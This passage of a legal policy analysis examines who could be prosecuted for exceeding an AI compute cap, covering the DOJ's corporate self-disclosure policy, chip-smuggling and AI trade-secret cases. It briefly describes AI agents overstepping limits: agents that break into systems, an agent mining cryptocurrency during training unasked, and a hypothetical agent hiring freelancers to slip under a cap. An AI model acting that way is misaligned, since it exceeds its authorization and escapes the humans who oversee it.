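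Hacking would be the obvious charge, but the main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access a computer intentionally or knowingly without authorization. Les Leopold, writing in Common Dreams, calls this a potential loophole and wants prosecutors to test it in federal court. They would probably struggle, because even the Act's reckless damage offence requires intentional access, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted the agents to break in. California has barred companies from arguing that an AI acted autonomously, but only in civil cases, and a company can still dispute that it caused the harm or could have foreseen it.

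Older law covers people who commit crimes through someone who does not understand what is happening. Krook gives the English case of Saunders and Archer, in which a husband gave his wife a poisoned apple and she unknowingly passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder. US federal law similarly punishes anyone who wilfully causes another to do something that would be a crime if he did it himself. Mukherjee and Chang consider an AI system the perfect example of such an "innocent agent". If Frank told his AI agent to train past the cap and log the extra work under another model's name, he would be as guilty as if he had typed the commands himself. The rule does not apply, though, when the person giving the instructions wanted nothing illegal.

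Mukherjee and Chang propose a way of finding human fault in such cases, which they call Operational Agency. They would not treat the AI as a person. Investigators would examine three features of the system as evidence about the people who built and used it:

- **Its goals**, as evidence of what those people intended.
- **Its predictions**, including any warnings in its logs, as evidence of what they could have foreseen.
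- **Its safeguards**, as evidence of how much care they took.

The investigators would then draw a graph of the people, companies and AI agents involved. They would draw an arrow from one to another for each influence, such as an instruction or a design choice, and weight it as heavy, moderate or light based on the three features.

In the compute example, one arrow would run from Frank to the agent because he told it to start the job. It would probably be light, since he asked for something that sounded routine. Another would run from the infrastructure team to the agent, because the team let it start large jobs without checking the total. That arrow would be heavier, because a rule blocking any job that exceeded the cap would have been easy to add. It would be heavier still if the agent's own log had shown a projected total of 1.1 × 10^24 before the job began.

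This is a sensible way to organize an investigation, and it would draw attention to the design of the scheduling system, which prosecutors might otherwise overlook. But it mostly produces evidence of negligence. Mukherjee and Chang would treat a developer as knowing about risks that its system had flagged, and they suggest that ignoring machine-generated warnings could amount to wilful blindness. For an individual, that goes too far unless someone read the warning or deliberately avoided it, because a log entry that nobody opened does not prove what Frank believed.

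The framework is also untested in criminal law. Its five case studies are all civil or constitutional disputes: a robotaxi accident, discrimination in housing, discrimination in hiring, a police alert system and alleged price-fixing by landlords. Two experts could reasonably give the same arrow different weights, and such a disagreement matters more in a criminal trial, where the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

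Krook examines what happens if an AI agent plans a crime and hires people online to carry out parts of it. Each person might do something innocent, such as renting a van, without knowing the plan. An agent could similarly get round a compute cap by paying freelancers to open cloud accounts, each too small to attract attention. For each of five scenarios, Krook asks whether the user, the agent, the developer or the hired helper would be liable. Only one of the 20 outcomes is clear liability, for a user who deliberately orders a crime. Ten depend on what the person knew, intended or neglected, and in the other nine the party escapes liability.

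These totals overstate the gap, because five of the nine belong to the AI agents, which no court could punish anyway. The scenario closest to Frank's is a "misaligned" agent that commits a crime while pursuing a lawful request. Krook concludes that neither the user, who did not intend the crime, nor the developer, who did not foresee it, would be liable. A frontier developer, however, may have built the agent itself and also given it access to the chips and told it what to do. The company could not then claim that it only made the tool and a customer misused it, and its engineers would know far more than an ordinary user about how the agent tends to behave.

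The defence that nobody could have foreseen the agent's behaviour will also become less convincing with time. Krook mentions an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that started mining cryptocurrency during training without being asked. A manager who knows of that case, or of Hugging Face, has reason to expect that an agent may use computers in ways nobody approved. Krook compares the user to the keeper of a dangerous animal, who under English law can be liable for the harm it does, even without fault, if he knew what it was like. That rule is meant to compensate victims and would be a harsh basis for prison. For a compute cap, legislators could more simply make it an offence for a manager to let an agent start a large training job without human approval. The offence would be the manager's own act, so nobody would need to analyse the agent's.

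### Approvals, a ledger and signatures

Much of the difficulty in Frank's case comes from poor record-keeping, which legislators could forbid. They could require a named person to approve each run and answer for it until a successor signed for it. Daniel could then not leave without handing Erin the run and its compute total so far. Every job started by an AI agent would have to carry the name of the human who authorized it, and the scheduler would refuse jobs without one.

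Krook doubts that human approval can work for AI agents in general, because they make so many decisions that reviewing each one would slow them drastically, and because reviewers may come to trust the system too much. The objection is weaker for large training jobs, which are rare. If only jobs above 10^22 FLOPs needed a signature, a model would need at most 100 signatures before it reached the cap.

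The second requirement would be a running ledger of the computation each model had used. Before Frank's job began, the ledger would have stood at 9.5 × 10^23, and the scheduler could have rejected a request that would take it to 1.1 × 10^24. The ledger would have to include jobs too small to need a signature, or an agent could exceed the cap through a series of small jobs. It would also have to record computation by model instead of by project. Otherwise Frank could take the model Erin had finished, rename it and start again from zero.

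A regulator would need to set a rule for counting operations to prevent the argument over 36% and 40%. It might also require special permission above 9 × 10^23 operations to allow for errors. Erin's extension would then have prompted a check as well. The cloud company's bills would provide a figure that the developer's staff could not easily alter.

Finally, each approver would sign a declaration stating the model's total compute before and after the job and confirming that they had checked the ledger. If Frank signed for 1.1 × 10^24, he would know about the breach. If he signed without looking, he would have lied about his own conduct, and that lie would be far easier to prove than what he knew about a training run. A manager who checked a ledger that someone else had falsified would have a good defence, and investigators could look for the person who had changed the entry.

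Kierans and colleagues recommend similar habits for general AI risk management, including written reasons for risky decisions and defined roles that stop people relying too heavily on automated decisions. They cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that its governance system had encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while maintaining formal compliance. A compute ledger could fail in the same way if managers signed the software's output without checking it.

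Companies also have a reason not to keep such records voluntarily, because a good ledger is evidence against them and their staff. The law would therefore have to make it an offence to run a large training job without one. That offence would be easy to prove and, if the law named the person responsible for the ledger, easy to trace to that person. The penalty would have to be heavy enough that nobody planning to exceed the cap would prefer to be caught without a ledger.

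## How the US Justice Department decides whether to charge individuals

Most of the evidence against someone like Frank would be on his employer's computers. Prosecutors could demand it with subpoenas and search warrants, but they would have to know what to ask for, and the company's lawyers would understand it much sooner. The US Justice Department therefore offers companies lenient treatment, known as cooperation credit, in return for evidence about the people involved.

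Under the Department's manual, prosecutors should generally charge a person who has committed a federal crime if the admissible evidence will probably secure a conviction. They can decline to if the case serves no substantial federal interest, if another jurisdiction can prosecute effectively, or if a non-criminal remedy is adequate. When the suspect is a company, they also weigh how much it has cooperated and how much a conviction would hurt its employees and shareholders. A company therefore has more to bargain with than Frank, though he could offer to testify against someone more senior.

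### What companies have had to hand over

After the 2008 financial crisis, critics attacked the Department for settling with banks without charging their leaders. In September 2015, Deputy Attorney General Sally Yates responded with a memo that denied companies any cooperation credit unless they provided all the relevant facts about every individual involved in the misconduct. Yates also told prosecutors not to settle with a company unless they had a clear plan for the individual cases, and to explain in writing any decision not to charge individuals.

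Under that rule, Frank's employer would have had to report on Daniel and Erin, who approved the earlier jobs, as well as on Frank and the head of research. In November 2018, Yates's successor Rod Rosenstein narrowed the duty to people "substantially involved in or responsible for" the crime. He argued that investigations were stalling while companies collected facts about employees whom nobody would prosecute. Under the narrower rule, the company would have made the first judgement about whose part was substantial, and it could have left out Daniel and Erin even though their approvals are needed to explain the breach.

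Lisa Monaco, who held the same post under President Biden, restored the duty to report on everyone in October 2021. In September 2022 she told prosecutors to finish investigating individuals before settling with the company, or at least to have a plan for doing so. She also ordered every part of the Department that prosecutes corporate crime to publish a policy on companies that report themselves (Covington, 2023).

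The Justice Department revised its *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* in May 2025, when Matthew Galeotti led the division. The law firm Benesch reports that his accompanying memo made individuals the division's top enforcement priority. The revised policy still required companies seeking leniency to give facts about everyone involved, "regardless of their position, status, or seniority". Companies that met the conditions had previously earned only a presumption that prosecutors would not charge them, but the new text said that the division "will decline to prosecute".

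### The bargain in the 2026 policy

On 10 March 2026 the Department extended this policy, almost word for word, to all its corporate criminal cases except antitrust ones, which have their own leniency programme. WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026) compares the two versions. The best outcome for a company is a declination, a decision not to charge it. The next best is a non-prosecution agreement, a contract under which the company accepts conditions and prosecutors file no charges.

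| Tier | The company's position | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Part I | It reported the offence voluntarily, cooperated fully and fixed the problem promptly, and there are no aggravating circumstances | A declination, though it must give up its profits from the offence and compensate victims |
| Part II | It cooperated and fixed the problem, but its good-faith report did not count as voluntary or aggravating circumstances call for a criminal settlement | Usually a non-prosecution agreement of under three years, with no outside monitor and 50% to 75% off the fine |
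| Part III | It met only some of the conditions | Whatever prosecutors decide, with at most 50% off the fine |

Prosecutors take the discount in Part II from the bottom of the fine range in the federal sentencing guidelines. If the bottom of the range were $100 million, the company would pay between $25 million and $50 million. The 2025 version fixed the discount at 75%, so the company would have paid $25 million.

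The aggravating circumstances include a serious offence, severe harm, misconduct that was egregious or widespread in the company, and a criminal record. Prosecutors may still decline to prosecute the company when one of these is present, after weighing it against the company's cooperation.

A report counts as voluntary only if the Department did not already know of the offence and was not about to find out. If an employee has reported the matter both internally and to the Department, the company can still qualify by coming forward as soon as it reasonably can, and within 120 days at most.

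Under the 2025 text, whose core requirements the new policy keeps, a report is not voluntary if the company already had a duty to make it to the Justice Department. If a law capping compute required developers to report every overrun to the Department, they could not earn a declination by making those reports. The law's drafters could avoid this by having developers report to a separate AI agency, but a company would generally have to tell the Department as well to qualify for a declination.

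To cooperate fully, a company must volunteer facts prosecutors have not asked for, say where each came from and produce documents held overseas. It must also make its officers and employees available for interviews, although they can invoke their constitutional right to silence. The company can keep its legal advice confidential, so prosecutors may never learn what Frank told its lawyers.

The employees receive nothing under this bargain. The company must discipline those who took part, those who failed to supervise them and managers with authority over the area. Frank and the head of research could both lose their jobs before a prosecutor decides whether either committed a crime. The Justice Department's Criminal Division has run a separate pilot programme for individuals who come forward themselves, partly to make companies worry that somebody else will report first.

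Prosecutors also have to be careful about how a company gets its employees to talk. In *United States v. Connolly* (2019), a federal judge in New York found that the government had in effect outsourced its investigation to Deutsche Bank. The bank's lawyers had interviewed a trader, Gavin Black, who would have lost his job for refusing. The judge treated his statements as compelled, so prosecutors could not use them against him. She let his conviction stand because prosecutors had not used the statements, though an appeals court later overturned it on other grounds. The 2025 policy says that the Criminal Division will not direct a company's internal investigation.

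A company might keep quiet instead. The law firm Steptoe advises that the choice depends on the Department's incentives, the cost of an investigation and the chance of discovery. In the earlier OpenAI illustration, if disclosure meant giving up the whole gain, the company would do better to stay silent unless getting caught meant losing the gain and paying a fine of about $65 billion.

A chief executive who had approved the illegal run would also expose herself to prosecution by disclosing it, so the policy is more likely to work when the offence began with more junior employees.

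### Export-control cases

The Department's National Security Division handles violations of export controls, the nearest existing equivalent to a compute cap. For a decade it offered companies less leniency than other divisions did, because it regarded these crimes as unusually serious. Under its 2024 policy, a company that reported itself, cooperated and fixed the problem could normally expect a non-prosecution agreement. The 2026 policy replaced that agreement with a declination, which is a decision not to prosecute.

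Fagell, Sandberg-Zakian and Van (2026), in *DOJ's Superseding Policy Muddies Trade Crime Disclosures*, doubted that the change would matter much in practice. The new policy still lets prosecutors refuse a declination because of the "nature and seriousness of the offense", and the division might consider almost any export-control crime serious enough for refusal. Its earlier cases offered little guidance, since in ten years it had announced only four settlements under its own policies, two of them with organizations that were mainly the victims of dishonest employees.

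Two months later the division granted its first declination under the new policy, to the German engineering company Bosch. Two Bosch subsidiaries had sold sensors and software to the Chinese company Huawei between September 2020 and September 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Robert Bosch GmbH (Bosch) To Pay $36 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) values the sales at about $72 million. Bosch made the items outside the United States, but American rules required a licence for the sales because the items were the product of American technology or software and Huawei was on a list of restricted buyers.

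In its letter to Bosch's lawyers, the Justice Department (2026) said that the company's trade compliance staff were "ill-equipped" to give accurate advice about the rule. Other companies had pointed out that the rule might apply, but Bosch missed several such opportunities to stop. The crime requires wilfulness, and Bosch maintained that its mistakes were not wilful. The Department did not say whether it agreed. It credited Bosch with reporting early, cooperating and adding 66 people to its compliance organization, and closed the inquiry. Bosch had to give up $11.4 million in profits, part of which it had already covered through a $36.2 million civil penalty.

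The Justice Department's *National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* reports no aggravating circumstances, so four years of sales to Huawei evidently did not count as one. This answers part of Fagell and colleagues' question. A developer that knowingly broke a compute cap could expect less sympathy from prosecutors than a company that seems to have misunderstood a complicated rule.

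The letter says it does not protect any individual. But the Department also decided "not to investigate further", and further investigation is how it would have found out whether anyone at Bosch was guilty. The warnings from other companies could prove knowledge or wilful blindness if a particular manager read them, understood them and carried on selling. Prosecutors can reopen the case if they learn something new, but now that they have stopped looking, someone else will probably have to bring it to them.

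### How often prosecutors charge anyone

In *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015), the law professor Brandon Garrett examined 306 agreements from 2001 to 2014 in which federal prosecutors settled with a company without convicting it. Prosecutors charged individuals in 104 of these cases, or 34%. Most of the people charged were middle managers, not senior officers.

Garrett's count ends before the Yates memo, so it doesn't measure the memo's effect. Some of the other 202 cases may also have involved no provable crime by any one person, as with Frank's three approvals. Still, the figure suggests how weak the threat might look to people inside a company. If the authorities had a 30% chance of detecting a breach and charged somebody in a third of the cases they settled, the chance that anyone at the company faced charges would be about 10%, and lower for a particular executive.

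Later figures do not suggest that prosecutors have become more aggressive. According to the Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse at Syracuse University, federal white-collar prosecutions fell from more than 10,000 in the 2011 financial year to fewer than 5,000 in 2021. These totals include many small frauds unconnected to large companies, so they are only a rough guide to the risk for executives. *Corporate Convictions Have Plunged Under Trump* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reports that convictions of companies and prosecutions of their executives have both fallen under the current administration, though this newsletter is a weaker source than Garrett's data. One of its examples is the Chinese company Alibaba. In June 2026, Alibaba and its American payment processor agreed to pay $600 million over sales of illegal drugs and pill presses. Both companies received non-prosecution agreements,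 and the newsletter found no announced case against an individual.

Some of the largest export-control settlements follow the same pattern. Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for supplying a Chinese military university. Its head of sales in China had told colleagues to write the customer's real name only in Chinese characters because the subject was too sensitive. That instruction is much stronger evidence of a guilty mind than anything in the Bosch letter, but the Department announced no charges against any employee when it announced the plea.

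In February 2026, Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to a civil penalty of about $252 million for shipping machines through South Korea to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC without licences. The company said the Justice Department had closed its investigation without taking action. No individuals were charged alongside that settlement either.

### Why the threat may fade

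A company usually settles because it can pay the fine and wants the case to end. An executive who faces years in prison has more reason to insist on a trial, and a complicated trial can occupy several prosecutors for months. They may also lose, as they did when a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy even though five finance chiefs who had pleaded guilty testified that he knew about the fraud. A prosecutor with limited time could reasonably prefer to settle with the company.

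The government can also cut the staff available for such cases. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the National Security Division's corporate enforcement unit. The division has continued to bring cases, such as Cadence and Bosch, but without a dedicated team.

A change of administration can end the prosecution of individuals even after their company has cooperated fully. In 2016 the technology company Cognizant reported suspicions that its managers had authorized a bribe of about $2 million for a building permit in India. In 2019 the Department declined to prosecute the company but charged its former president, Gordon Coburn, and its former chief legal officer, Steven Schwartz. Both denied the charges. In 2025, as the trial approached, President Trump ordered a pause and review of foreign-bribery enforcement, and prosecutors dropped the case.

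Prosecutors normally have five years to bring federal charges, so an executive who broke a compute cap in 2027 might be charged under the next administration. Galeotti expects the 2026 policy to last "for some time", according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Announces First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations* reports that the Department has since told its new Fraud Division to follow its broader corporate enforcement policies. But a stable written policy would not have stopped prosecutors from dropping the Cognizant case. They dropped it because the President's priorities had changed, not because of the terms offered to companies.

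The President can also pardon someone who has been convicted. In 2022, a jury convicted Trevor Milton, founder of the electric-truck company Nikola, of defrauding investors. A judge sentenced him to four years in prison, but he was still free during his appeal when Trump pardoned him in March 2025. The pardon also ended prosecutors' attempt to make him pay investors about $680 million.

Changpeng Zhao, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, fared worse. He pleaded guilty in 2023 to failing to maintain an effective programme against money laundering, paid a $50 million fine and spent four months in prison. Trump pardoned him in October 2025, after he had served his sentence.

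Pardons of executives are rare, but they matter if people expect one when deciding whether to break a rule. Suppose an executive sees a 10% chance of a five-year sentence, or an average of six months in prison. If she also sees a one-in-three chance of a pardon before she serves any of it, the average falls to four months. The head of a company that the government considers vital to national security might think a pardon more likely. A president can also pardon someone before any charge is filed, so a departing administration could protect an executive from prosecution under the next.

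If an American president pardoned an executive for exceeding the cap in an international agreement, China might reasonably conclude that the United States did not intend to enforce the cap.

### What prosecutors get for a declination

Defenders of the Department's approach argue that leniency toward companies helps prosecutors get evidence against individuals. In the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Releases First-Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy for All Criminal Cases*, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche said that the policy encourages companies to come forward "so that we may hold accountable the individual wrongdoers". By giving up a corporate conviction, prosecutors may learn of an offence years earlier, or of one they would otherwise have missed, and obtain witnesses they could not have found alone.

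The first case under the 2026 policy fits this account. According to Mondaq's *DOJ Issues First Resolution Under Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, the Department declined to prosecute Balt, a French medical device company, over alleged foreign bribery. Balt had reported the matter during its own investigation and gave up about $1.2 million. The same day, the Department revealed the indictment of two individuals for bribery and money laundering.

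The National Security Division's four earlier settlements are also more encouraging than the Cadence and Applied Materials cases:

| Company | What the company received | What happened to individuals |
|---|---|---|
| SAP, software (2021) | Non-prosecution agreement | No announced charges |
| MilliporeSigma, biochemicals (2024) | Declination | A salesperson and an accomplice pleaded guilty |
| Universities Space Research Association, a NASA contractor (2025) | Declination | An employee pleaded guilty and received 20 months in prison |
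| White Deer, private equity, and its subsidiary Unicat (2025) | Declination for White Deer, non-prosecution agreement for Unicat | Unicat's former chief executive pleaded guilty |

Prosecutors obtained convictions in three of the four cases. In two of those three, the employees had deceived their own employer, which therefore had good reason to report them. In the third, White Deer reported misconduct that had taken place at Unicat before White Deer bought it. None of these companies had to give evidence against its own current leaders, as a developer might if its chief executive had approved an illegal run. Cognizant came closest, because its disclosure led to charges against its president, but he never stood trial.

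Cadence had not reported itself and received only partial credit for cooperating, so a defender of the policy could say that the absence of individual charges there shows why prosecutors need companies to come forward. This argument fits Bosch less well, because Bosch reported itself and cooperated, and the Department still closed the inquiry without announcing charges against anyone. Perhaps nobody at Bosch had acted wilfully, but the public cannot know, because the letter does not discuss any individual's conduct.

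Congress could revive part of the Yates memo for a compute cap. Before granting a developer a declination, prosecutors would have to establish who approved the run and what each of those people knew. If they charged nobody, they would have to publish their reasons, leaving out names where necessary. Some companies might be slower to report violations if they knew the inquiry would continue afterward. But under the present policy, a developer can supply all the facts it has and receive its declination before anyone has decided whether the person who approved the run committed a crime.

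## Prosecutions so far: chip smuggling and AI trade secrets

No prosecutor has charged anyone with exceeding a compute cap, because no cap is in force. The nearest equivalents are American cases against people accused of smuggling AI chips to China and against engineers who took AI secrets from their employers. Both crimes already carry long prison terms, so the cases give some idea of who would be at risk if governments attached similar sentences to AI rules.

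### The offences

| Offence | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking export controls (Export Control Reform Act of 2018) | The defendant wilfully exported something without the necessary licence, or conspired to | 20 years |
| Smuggling goods out of the United States (18 U.S.C. 554) | The defendant knowingly exported goods illegally | 10 years |
| Theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. 1832) | The defendant took a secret to benefit someone other than its owner, intending or knowing that the owner would suffer | 10 years |
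| Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. 1831) | The defendant took a secret intending or knowing that this would benefit a foreign government | 15 years |

An individual who breaks export controls also risks a fine of up to $1 million. The Commerce Department can impose a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction, or more for small transactions, without proving a guilty state of mind.

The prison terms apply to each count, so the totals in news reports can be misleading. Tom's Hardware's *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China* says the defendants faced up to 200 years in prison over about $3.89 million of equipment. (Two of the four were Chinese nationals.) Judges start from sentencing guidelines, which usually recommend far less than the maximum, and often let a defendant serve the sentences for several counts at the same time.

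### The chip-smuggling cases

Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to send Nvidia's most powerful AI chips to China. Smugglers usually hide the destination by selling first to a company in another country, such as Malaysia or Thailand. The table lists the main American cases. The conduct described is what prosecutors allege, except where a defendant has pleaded guilty.

| Defendants | Role | Conduct | Value | Main charge | Latest reported outcome |
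|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Hao Hsu and Hao Global | Texas trader and his company | Exported chips with false shipping papers | At least $160 million, including attempts | Smuggling | Both pleaded guilty in October 2025; Hsu's sentencing set for February 2026 |
| Fanyue Gong | Owner of a New York technology company | Had workers relabel chips for export | More than $30 million seized | Conspiracy to smuggle | In custody in December 2025 |
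| Benlin Yuan | Chief executive of a Beijing company's US subsidiary | Recruited inspectors and agreed to have them hide the chips' destination | No separate figure | Conspiracy to break export controls | In custody in December 2025 |
| Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen | Traders; Raymond founded an Alabama hardware distributor | Sent chips through Malaysia and Thailand | $3.89 million | Conspiracy to break export controls | Charged in November 2025 |
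| Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang | Operators of ALX Solutions, a California trading company | Made more than 20 shipments through Southeast Asia | $28.4 million in one shipment | Breaking export controls | Charged in August 2025 |
| Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English | Would-be buyers | Tried to order 750 servers in the names of Thai companies | About $170 million | Conspiracy to smuggle | Charged in March 2026 |
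| Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw | Co-founder and director of Super Micro | Diverted servers to China | At least $510 million | Conspiracy to break export controls | Pleaded not guilty; trial in March 2027 |
| Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang | Super Micro sales manager in Taiwan | Same scheme | Same | Same | Fugitive |
| Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun | Super Micro contractor | Staged fake servers and lied to an inspector | Same | Same | Pleaded guilty in October 2026; sentencing in September 2027 |

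On 8 December 2025, the government announced Operation Gatekeeper, its investigation of Hsu, Gong and Yuan. According to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025), the US Attorney in Houston said Hsu's was the first conviction in a case of AI technology diverted abroad. He also called Hao Global a shell company with almost no assets. A fine on the company would therefore have had little effect unless prosecutors could also hold Hsu liable.

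Hsu's state of mind was easy to prove. He had acknowledged in writing that the chips could not leave the country without a licence, and then described them in shipping papers as "Computer Servers", according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. Prosecutors estimated that about $50 million of chips reached China. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes similar concealment in Gong's case, where his workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company, "SANDKYAN".

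Prosecutors could use the same kind of evidence against a developer who disguised an illegal training run. They would not have it against an engineer who sincerely misread the rule for counting operations, because she would have had no reason to hide anything.

The most important of these cases involves Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian company ordered the servers, had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. To fool Commerce Department inspectors, Sun and another broker allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers and used a hair dryer to move the serial-number stickers, and surveillance cameras recorded the pair.

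The Southeast Asian company bought $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. News reports often give this figure as the amount the group diverted, but the specific diversion alleged is of at least $510 million of servers that went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October under a deal with prosecutors, Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. The terms are not public, so it is unclear whether he will testify against Liaw. Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* that the court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after learning that a grand jury had demanded documents from the company. Liaw's lawyer argued that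 those documents might help the defence.

Constantin also reports that prosecutors charged a California man around the start of October with sending $300 million of AI servers to China.

### Cases in Singapore and Taiwan

In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about where the equipment would end up. A government minister valued the equipment at about $390 million. Singapore does not generally enforce other countries' export controls, so prosecutors based the charges on the alleged lies, not the shipments.

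On 13 November 2026 Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said it was investigating Super Micro and had received only limited cooperation, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*. Super Micro replied that it had been responsive.

Taiwanese investigators detained four Super Micro employees for questioning in July 2026. Taiwan later indicted nine people over the smuggling of Nvidia B300 chips, according to *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* (Tom's Hardware).

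### Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the data centres that train its AI models. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes the material, which covered Google's own AI chips (Tensor Processing Units), its systems built on graphics processors, a specialized network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. According to the 2024 indictment, he copied text into the Notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those, which helped him avoid detection.

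While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, and then founded another, Zhisuan. A Zhisuan document said of Google's computing platform, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. When he travelled to China to promote the company, he had an intern scan his badge so that he would seem to be in the office.

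In early December 2023, Google noticed that Ding had uploaded more files while in China. Ding told a company investigator that he wanted a record of his work. He signed a statement that he had deleted the files, but didn't mention the earlier uploads. Later that month he resigned, and Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. Google locked his laptop, searched its network records and found about a year of uploads. It also found the badge trick on security footage. The FBI searched his home in January 2024 and arrested him that March.

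On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The maximum sentences added up to 175 years. But on 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. The judge found too little evidence that, at the time of the uploads, Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government.

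The timing mattered because some of the strongest evidence came after the uploads. Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme in late 2023, saying that he planned to help China reach an international level of computing power. A jury cannot simply assume that he had the same purpose a year earlier. Prosecutors in a compute case would face a similar problem if an executive's most incriminating message came after the run.

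On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervision. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* gives the range recommended by the guidelines as zero to six months. The judge thought that too low for a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". The range depends heavily on the loss that prosecutors can prove, which may be small when a company catches an engineer before he has made much use of the secret he copied. A sentence of less than a year may matter to Ding, a permanent resident of the United States, because a theft sentence of a full year can make deportation much harder to avoid.

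Ding must also pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution (Business Today, *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*). His lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

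### Anthony Levandowski

Anthony Levandowski, an earlier Google engineer who helped lead the company's self-driving car project, received a longer sentence and served none of it. He downloaded thousands of the project's files before leaving in January 2016, then founded a self-driving truck company that Uber bought later that year. Waymo, which had taken over Google's project, became suspicious after a supplier accidentally sent it a drawing of an Uber circuit board that resembled one of Waymo's.

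Waymo sued Uber, and the judge, William Alsup, referred the matter to prosecutors. They charged Levandowski with 33 counts in 2019, and he pleaded guilty to one. In August 2020 Alsup sentenced him to 18 months in prison but let him delay serving it until the Covid-19 pandemic had eased. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he began serving the sentence.

Uber settled Waymo's lawsuit by giving Waymo shares worth about $245 million, but denied using its secrets. Prosecutors did not charge Uber or anyone who had approved the acquisition of Levandowski's company.

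### Who gets charged

The American cases above involve 17 people, not counting the California man charged around the start of October. Twelve were brokers or other traders who allegedly dealt in chips for themselves, for their own small companies or for foreign buyers. One of them, Sun, worked with Super Micro as a contractor. Ding and Levandowski took secrets from their own employer.

That leaves Liaw, Chang and Yuan, who worked for established companies that could have profited from what they allegedly did. Chang was a sales manager, so only Liaw and Yuan were executives, and either may not have been acting for his company. Supermicro said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that the alleged conduct violated its policies, and its chief executive, Charles Liang, later called the company a victim. But the US Attorney in Manhattan said in the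 Justice Department's announcement that the defendants had acted "to drive sales and generate revenues". Yuan allegedly helped a Hong Kong logistics company, but also discussed a cover story that his own company could use to recover chips the authorities had detained.

The California man might belong with Liaw and Yuan, since Tom's Hardware describes him as a technology chief executive, but that depends on whether his company was an established business or existed mainly to make the sales. None of these defendants ran a frontier developer or faced charges over how a company trained or released an AI model.

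The small number of executives prosecuted does not prove that few of them break these laws. Companies have good reasons to report thieves and suspicious customers, but much less reason to report a senior executive who brought in sales. Google had the records of Ding's uploads, and The Daily Signal reported that Nvidia and Super Micro tipped off investigators about the attempted purchases in the case against Zheng, Kelly and English. By contrast, large suppliers such as Cadence and Applied Materials have settled export cases without announced charges against their staff.

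Super Micro's inquiries show how hard it can be for a company to discover such conduct itself. In 2024 a board member reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at the company knew of chips being diverted. Gerut points out that Liaw's scheme was under way at the time, according to the prosecutors' timeline. A second investigation, which ended in August 2026, found no evidence that the current senior managers had known about the scheme. The company dismissed some employees but gave few details about the findings.

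In the Huawei case, by contrast, prosecutors tried only the company. On 24 November 2026 a jury in Brooklyn convicted it on 10 of 12 counts, including conspiracy to steal trade secrets and bank fraud, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (2026). The jury acquitted it of racketeering, the most serious charge. Prosecutors had also charged its finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, but dropped her case under a deal that let her return to China in 2021. Huawei could owe billions of dollars when the court sentences it in September 2027, but no one will go to prison as a result of the verdict. Huawei plans to appeal.

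If prosecutors charged a developer's chief executive with breaking a compute cap, the case would probably look most like Liaw's. They would have to show what a senior figure in a large company knew about an operation others carried out.

### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

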